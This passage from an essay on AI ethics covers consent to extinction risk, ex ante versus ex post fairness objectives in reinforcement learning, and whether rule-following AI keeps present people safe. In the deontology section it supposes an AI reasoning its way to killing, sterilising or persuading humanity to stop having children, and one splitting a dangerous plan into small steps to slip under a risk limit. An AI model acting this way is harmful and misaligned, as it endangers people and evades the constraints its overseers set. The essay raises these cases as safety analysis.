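Häggström also discusses the *Faust parameter*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of human extinction someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying this limit to one product at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Each release might look acceptable by itself, so people would need to consent to the whole series.

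In medicine, each patient must consent. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would in effect ban any project that affects everyone, and would have prevented much of the technological progress that has made people richer. But if we require anything less, some people will face the risk without having agreed to it, and he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that we then shouldn't speak of informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

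Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent in the paper. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked, would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000, though this is his impression rather than a survey result. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to launch anyway on the grounds that people are confused about what is good for them.

The first commenter also complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replies that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the risks and benefits to help her choose. Likewise, we can study what a launch would do for people without settling who ought to decide. He expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question may be how the people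 involved should try to influence it.

This is a fair defence of the calculation. Knowing that a launch would raise her life expectancy can help someone decide whether to agree to it. But it can't replace her agreement, just as a surgeon with a good record still can't operate on a patient who has refused.

An ex ante contractualist can use this distinction to object to a gamble that improves everyone's prospects. People have an interest in deciding which risks to take with their own lives, so they can object to a principle that lets a company or an AI decide for them. This resembles James's objection to forced medical experiments, which rests on people's interest in controlling their own bodies. But the contractualist must explain why the interest in choosing one's own risks outweighs the complaint of a dying patient who wants the launch and can't have it unless everyone else shares the risk.

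A vote would not fully resolve their disagreement. If a majority approves the launch, it risks the lives of people who voted against it and of children too young to vote. If a majority rejects it, some people who might have lived will die. The two groups may also differ systematically, because someone of 85 has much less to lose than someone of 15. Bostrom adds that if the decision were left to people who are neither very old nor very ill, they might always prefer to wait a few decades, and by the time they grew old, a younger group with the same reason for delay would have replaced them.

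## Would an AI designed around one of these views keep present people safe?

A designer who wanted an AI to act on one of these views would have to turn it into an objective. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, sometimes at random, and its *return* is the total reward from one run of the task. Multi-objective reinforcement learning tracks several totals at once. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses one for each person the system should treat fairly. A welfare function then combines the totals into a single number, and the designer has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over runs.

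### Ex ante and ex post objectives

If R is the list of everyone's returns, E an average over runs and u the welfare function, the two options are:

- **Scalarised expected returns (SER), u(E[R]).** Average each person's return, then apply the welfare function. This is ex ante evaluation.
- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR), E[u(R)].** Apply the welfare function to each run, then average. This is ex post evaluation.

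*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two views can recommend different policies. Its welfare function adds the logarithms of the returns, which ranks results in the same order as multiplying the returns together. The version below adds names and uses returns that reproduce the paper's scores.

| Policy | Ann's and Ben's returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | 9 and 1 | log 9 | log 9 |
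| Treat them equally | 4 and 4 | log 16 | log 16 |
| Favour Ben | 1 and 9 | log 9 | log 9 |
| Toss a coin to decide whom to favour | 9 and 1, or 1 and 9 | log 25 | log 9 |

An SER system tosses the coin, because Ann and Ben can then expect 5 each, while an ESR system gives them 4 each. The SER system has to stick to its plan, because if it recalculated after the coin landed, it would prefer equal treatment, much like the planner in Gustafsson's sequence of choices.

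An ESR system has to keep track of what each person has already received. Suppose Ann has already received 2 units. The possible totals for Ann and Ben are then 11 and 1, 6 and 4, or 3 and 9. The last pair has the highest product, so the system should now favour Ben.

Researchers disagree about which objective is fair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that only maximising the welfare of expected returns (SER) guarantees fair treatment, whereas *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* maximises expected welfare (ESR). *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) gives an example with a square-root utility function in which ESR chooses a sure 0.4 for each of two parties, although an even mixture of two other actions would give each an expected 0.5. This is the familiar violation of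 ex ante Pareto, which SER avoids as long as the utility function u rises with each party's return.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) suggests using ESR when the result of a single run matters most, and SER when the system will run many times and rewards accumulate. Using SER for repeated runs is sensible if someone who does badly in one run can do well in a later one. But later runs can't make up for a death, which is a strong reason not to use SER for lethal risks.

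A designer can combine both views. Kim and colleagues propose transforming the returns in each run, averaging the results, and then applying a second function that gives higher scores to more balanced averages. Such a system could account for both how each run ends and how people's prospects compare.

It may be hard to tell from outside which objective a system follows. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses games in which each ethical violation carries a penalty of 10. Under SER, good runs can offset bad ones, while under ESR each run is evaluated separately, but an observer can't tell which objective a system follows from its average score or average number of violations. A system that harms one person in every run has the same average as one that harms a thousand people in one run out of a thousand. Checking only the expected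 number of deaths would likewise reveal no difference between the independent-risk and shared-risk versions of the test case.

Neither averaging first nor averaging last is enough to protect present people. With square roots, the AI performs the act in all three versions above either way.

### Can an AI be fair both ex ante and ex post?

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) considers two people dividing 100 one-dollar bills and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $10,000. The ticket is worth $100 in expectation, so giving one person the ticket and the other the bills is fair ex ante. But once the result is known, one of them is certain to envy the other. If each takes $50 and one also gets the ticket, the division is unfair ex ante, but there is a 99% chance that both end up with the same amount.

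The conflict disappears for some milder kinds of uncertainty. For example, if people are dividing fishing grounds and the catches follow a standard model of random counts, any division that is fair ex ante also has the best possible chance of being fair ex post. The test case is more like the lottery ticket, because it also involves a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

Ex ante fairness is also easier to compute. A system can replace each good with its expected value and solve an ordinary division problem. Igarashi and Oh prove that even for two people, computing the probability that a given division will turn out fair is a hard counting problem. It is manageable when the possible values are small whole numbers. A designer might choose the ex ante objective just because it is easier to compute.

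If goods arrive one at a time and the system gives each to a random person, everyone's expected share is exactly fair. But *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that randomising doesn't improve the fairness a method can guarantee in every possible result, at least when the goods that arrive don't depend on earlier draws.

*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a system that divides a limited resource among n people. The system learns how much each person would benefit, one person at a time, and must decide each share immediately. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows all the benefits in advance. A number α sets how averse to inequality the system is. At α = 0 it maximises the sum of people's benefits, at ½ the sum of their square roots, at 1 their product, and as α grows without limit, the benefit to the worst-off person.

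| Aversion to inequality | Ex ante guarantee | Ex post guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| α between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| α = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| α above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n |

Each guarantee is the share of the prophet's welfare that a system that knows the probabilities can achieve even in the worst case. Ex post, the system does as well as the prophet at α = 1 by giving everyone an equal share. Above α = 1, it can't guarantee more than 1/n of the prophet's welfare, which equal shares already achieve. With 8 billion people, that guarantee is practically worthless.

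The ex ante guarantee is much better only if the system knows the probabilities. An AI that learns from data has only a finite sample of past cases, which may not show which person needs most of the resource. When α is above 1, its ex ante guarantee therefore also falls to 1/n. These are worst-case results, and a system might do much better in practice, but a designer who makes it very averse to inequality can promise less about its performance.

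People may also give an AI false information. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a facility when people report their own locations. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a two-mile street. Building in the middle gives each a one-mile journey. Tossing a coin to choose which home to build beside gives each the same expected journey, but one of them will have to travel two miles.

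Among methods that give nobody a reason to lie, tossing a coin between the two most extreme locations on a line is ideal ex ante, whereas the longest journey under the best ex post method can be 1.5 times the ideal in expectation. In spaces with many dimensions, the difference vanishes because both ratios approach 2, which is no better than always building at one chosen person's location. If the dimensions represent political issues, the ex ante approach may offer little advantage in a society that disagrees about many things.

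### When weight follows accurate predictions

All of these results assume a single set of probabilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, consider an AI acting for people who disagree about what will happen. They want its policy to be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, had shown that such a policy gradually gives more weight to people whose beliefs fit what the AI observes, rather than keeping Harsanyi's fixed weights.

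Suppose the AI works for Ann and Ben, with starting weights w_A and w_B. It should choose the plan with the highest value of

w_A × (Ann's expected utility by her beliefs) + w_B × (Ben's expected utility by his beliefs).

Each expectation covers everything the AI might observe. The part that depends on what it does after a particular observation h is

w_A P_A(h) E_A[U_A | h] + w_B P_B(h) E_B[U_B | h],

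where P_A(h) is the probability Ann gave to h beforehand, and E_A[U_A | h] is the utility she expects after h. After observing h, then, the AI multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to h. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived this rule in an earlier version of the work.

Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of a flood this year while Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. If there is a flood, Ann will then count nine times as much as Ben. If they give the same probabilities the next year and there is another flood, she will count 81 times as much.

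Both could agree to this in advance, because each expects to be right. They are in effect betting their future influence over the AI, much like the pair in Mongin and Pivato's example of spurious unanimity. But Ben will have the least influence in the circumstances he failed to foresee. If he had been certain there would be no flood, a flood would reduce his weight to zero. Unless Ann cared about him, the AI would then have no reason to save his life, even if doing so would be only a trivial inconvenience to her.

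A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for each person. But the policy would then generally no longer be Pareto-optimal, because Ann and Ben might both want to give up some protection in situations they consider unlikely in exchange for more influence in those they expect. So protecting everyone after a disaster may mean refusing a bargain they would all have accepted beforehand.

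In the test case everyone shares the same probabilities, so nobody's weight changes. In reality, someone who doubted that the AI could help future people would lose influence if evidence accumulated that it could. Future people would have no weight unless somebody included them among those the AI serves.

### Moral rules and safety

Engineers could give an AI moral rules to follow instead of a welfare function to maximise. *Deontological* theories say that we have duties, such as a duty not to kill, that don't depend mainly on whether the results would be good. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, calls an AI *safe* if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. He argues that an AI could still be unsafe even if engineers managed to make it follow plausible deontological rules.

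Moderate deontologists accept a *harm-benefit asymmetry*, under which the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving a similar benefit. D'Alessandro says that on such a view it is wrong to kill one person to save another, but may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. In the test case, the expected gain is a million times the loss. A moderate deontologist could say that a one-in-a-million chance of helping people doesn't justify a harm that a certain rescue would justify, but the asymmetry alone doesn't imply this.

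The asymmetry protects present people better in the variant where future people exist only if the act succeeds. Many deontologists think we have little or no reason to create people just because their lives would be good, so the AI would have little reason to sacrifice anyone to create them.

D'Alessandro shows how the same idea can become a threat to people now alive:

1. Every life contains suffering, and creating a person helps to cause that suffering.
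2. If harms count for much more than benefits, creating someone is wrong unless the good in her life greatly exceeds the bad.
3. Ordinary lives may not meet this standard, so having children is wrong.
4. An AI may expect humans to use it to create vast numbers of people, for example by settling other galaxies.
5. If it wants to minimise the wrongs it will commit over time, it may kill or disable everyone now, since it would count this as a much smaller wrong.

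He compares harming about 10^10 people now with helping to create 10^23 or more. An AI that would never sacrifice present people to create future people might therefore sacrifice them to prevent future people from existing.

Many deontologists would reject the fifth step, because they think we may not kill now even to avoid doing more killing later. D'Alessandro replies that a deontological AI might still sterilise people painlessly if it judged this permissible, or persuade them to stop having children. If it merely refused to help, its developers would probably replace it.

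The third step is also doubtful. Most people would take an argument that having children is wrong as evidence against its premises. D'Alessandro accepts this, but thinks we can't count on an AI to have the same common sense. So the seriousness of the threat depends partly on whether an AI would apply its principles literally even when they led to conclusions almost everyone finds absurd.

A rule requiring consent might not be safer. D'Alessandro says most contractualist and rights-based views forbid seriously harming people without their consent. A strict rule of this kind forbids all three versions of the test case, because no present person in it has agreed to the risk. But nobody can consent to being born, so the rule also leads to another argument against having children. People would object to an AI that acted on this argument, but contractualism gives weight only to reasonable objections,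 and an AI that was certain of its principles might dismiss theirs as unreasonable. D'Alessandro also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who finds no obvious contractualist objection to voluntary extinction.

Views that rule out adding up different people's harms raise a different danger. According to John Taurek, we have no more reason to prevent a million deaths than one, because nobody suffers the total. Some of his followers would decide whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of lives at stake on each side. D'Alessandro notes that if the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, this method would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

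A strict version of Scanlon's contractualism can be just as dangerous, though it isn't indifferent to numbers in quite the same way. Suppose an AI can either save one person from certain death or remove an even chance that everyone else will die. If certain death gives a person a complaint of 60, then judged ex ante, each of the others has a complaint of 30. An AI that compares complaints one at a time has to save the one person and leave an even chance that everyone else will die. Frick would avoid this by also counting the overall loss of life, and partial aggregation would let the smaller complaints add up.

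### How much risk should a prohibition allow?

If we let an AI follow any moral theory we like but forbid it to kill people, we have to decide how much risk of death to allow, because almost everything it might do has some chance of causing a death. If the rule forbids any chance at all, the AI can do almost nothing. D'Alessandro considers permitting an act if the probability that it is safe exceeds some threshold, but we would also have to decide which probability to use.

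| Version | Highest chance of death for any present person | Chance that at least one present person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Known-victims | certain | certain |
| Independent-risk | 1 in 8 million | almost certain |
| Shared-risk | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 million |

Suppose the AI may not impose a risk of death above one in a million. If the limit applies to each person separately, it forbids only the known-victims version. If it applies to the chance that anybody dies, it forbids the independent-risk version too, but would also rule out nearly any medicine or transport system used by billions of people. Under either rule, the AI may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

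A stricter limit on each person's risk, such as one in 10 million, would forbid all three versions. It would also stop the AI from giving a patient a life-saving drug that had a one in 5 million chance of killing her. D'Alessandro objects that any threshold is arbitrary and will sometimes be too high or too low. A threshold also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. If an AI has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, causing the thousand deaths is far better, but a rule that forbids both doesn't rank them.

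Small risks can also add up. Suppose the AI repeats the shared-risk act 500,000 times, enough to make good lives certain for future people. Each act has a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone, but over the whole series the chance is about 6%. An AI could therefore get around the limit by dividing a dangerous plan into many small steps.

One could instead give the AI a fixed budget for all the risk it will ever impose. A total of one in a million would allow about eight shared-risk acts. After those, the AI couldn't do anything with even a slight risk, however useful. All copies of the AI would also have to share the budget, or making more copies would increase the total risk they could impose.

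D'Alessandro cites five conditions that Barrington proposes for a satisfactory theory. It should forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the consequences, but let good consequences justify small enough risks. It should also make violations as mild as possible, take account of small probabilities and put more important duties first. These conditions could resolve the choice between a thousand deaths and extinction. But a risk of 1 in 8 million may well be small enough for good consequences to justify, and in the test case those consequences include better prospects for 10^15 people.

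### Raising someone's risk

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) offers a way to limit a rule against harming so that it doesn't forbid nearly everything. She responds to *The Paralysis Argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill 2021). Even a drive to the shops slightly changes when other people have children, and so which children they have. Some of those people and their descendants will suffer or cause serious harm over the centuries. Staying at home would merely allow whatever harms then occurred. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, it seems we should do as little as possible.

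Unruh explores the view that, other things being equal, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm. Driving to the shops will harm somebody in the distant future, but as far as we can tell, it doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer such a harm, so that harm gives us no special reason to stay at home. D'Alessandro thinks this is the right reply to the paralysis argument.

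All three versions of the test case increase someone's ex ante risk, either by making a thousand deaths certain or by slightly endangering everyone. The proposal therefore keeps the constraint against harming in all three, including the shared-risk version, which a one-in-a-million threshold allows.

But this shows only that the constraint still applies, not how strong it is. As we saw earlier, if the AI compares complaints one at a time, giving present people's complaints ten times the weight rules out all three versions. If it adds up gains and losses, the weight would have to exceed a million. The result depends much more on whether we add up gains and losses than on Unruh's condition.

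A commenter on the forum post *mogensen and macaskill the paralysis argument* suggests a similar constraint on the foreseeable effects on each person, with thresholds that could depend on the benefits. This would avoid a sharp cut-off, but the benefits in the test case are so large that it might also permit the spread risks.

An AI might also avoid increasing anyone's risk by combining a harmful act with a helpful one. Suppose it performs the independent-risk act but also makes roads safer, reducing each present person's risk of death by 1 in 8 million. Together the acts increase nobody's risk, so on Unruh's view the constraint would have no special force, although the independent-risk act would still kill about a thousand people. One could reply that the AI should have made the roads safer without killing anyone, and that we should judge the lethal act separately. Unruh's proposal would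 then need a rule about which acts to judge together. Combining acts is less of a threat to the named victims, since safer roads can't offset certain death.
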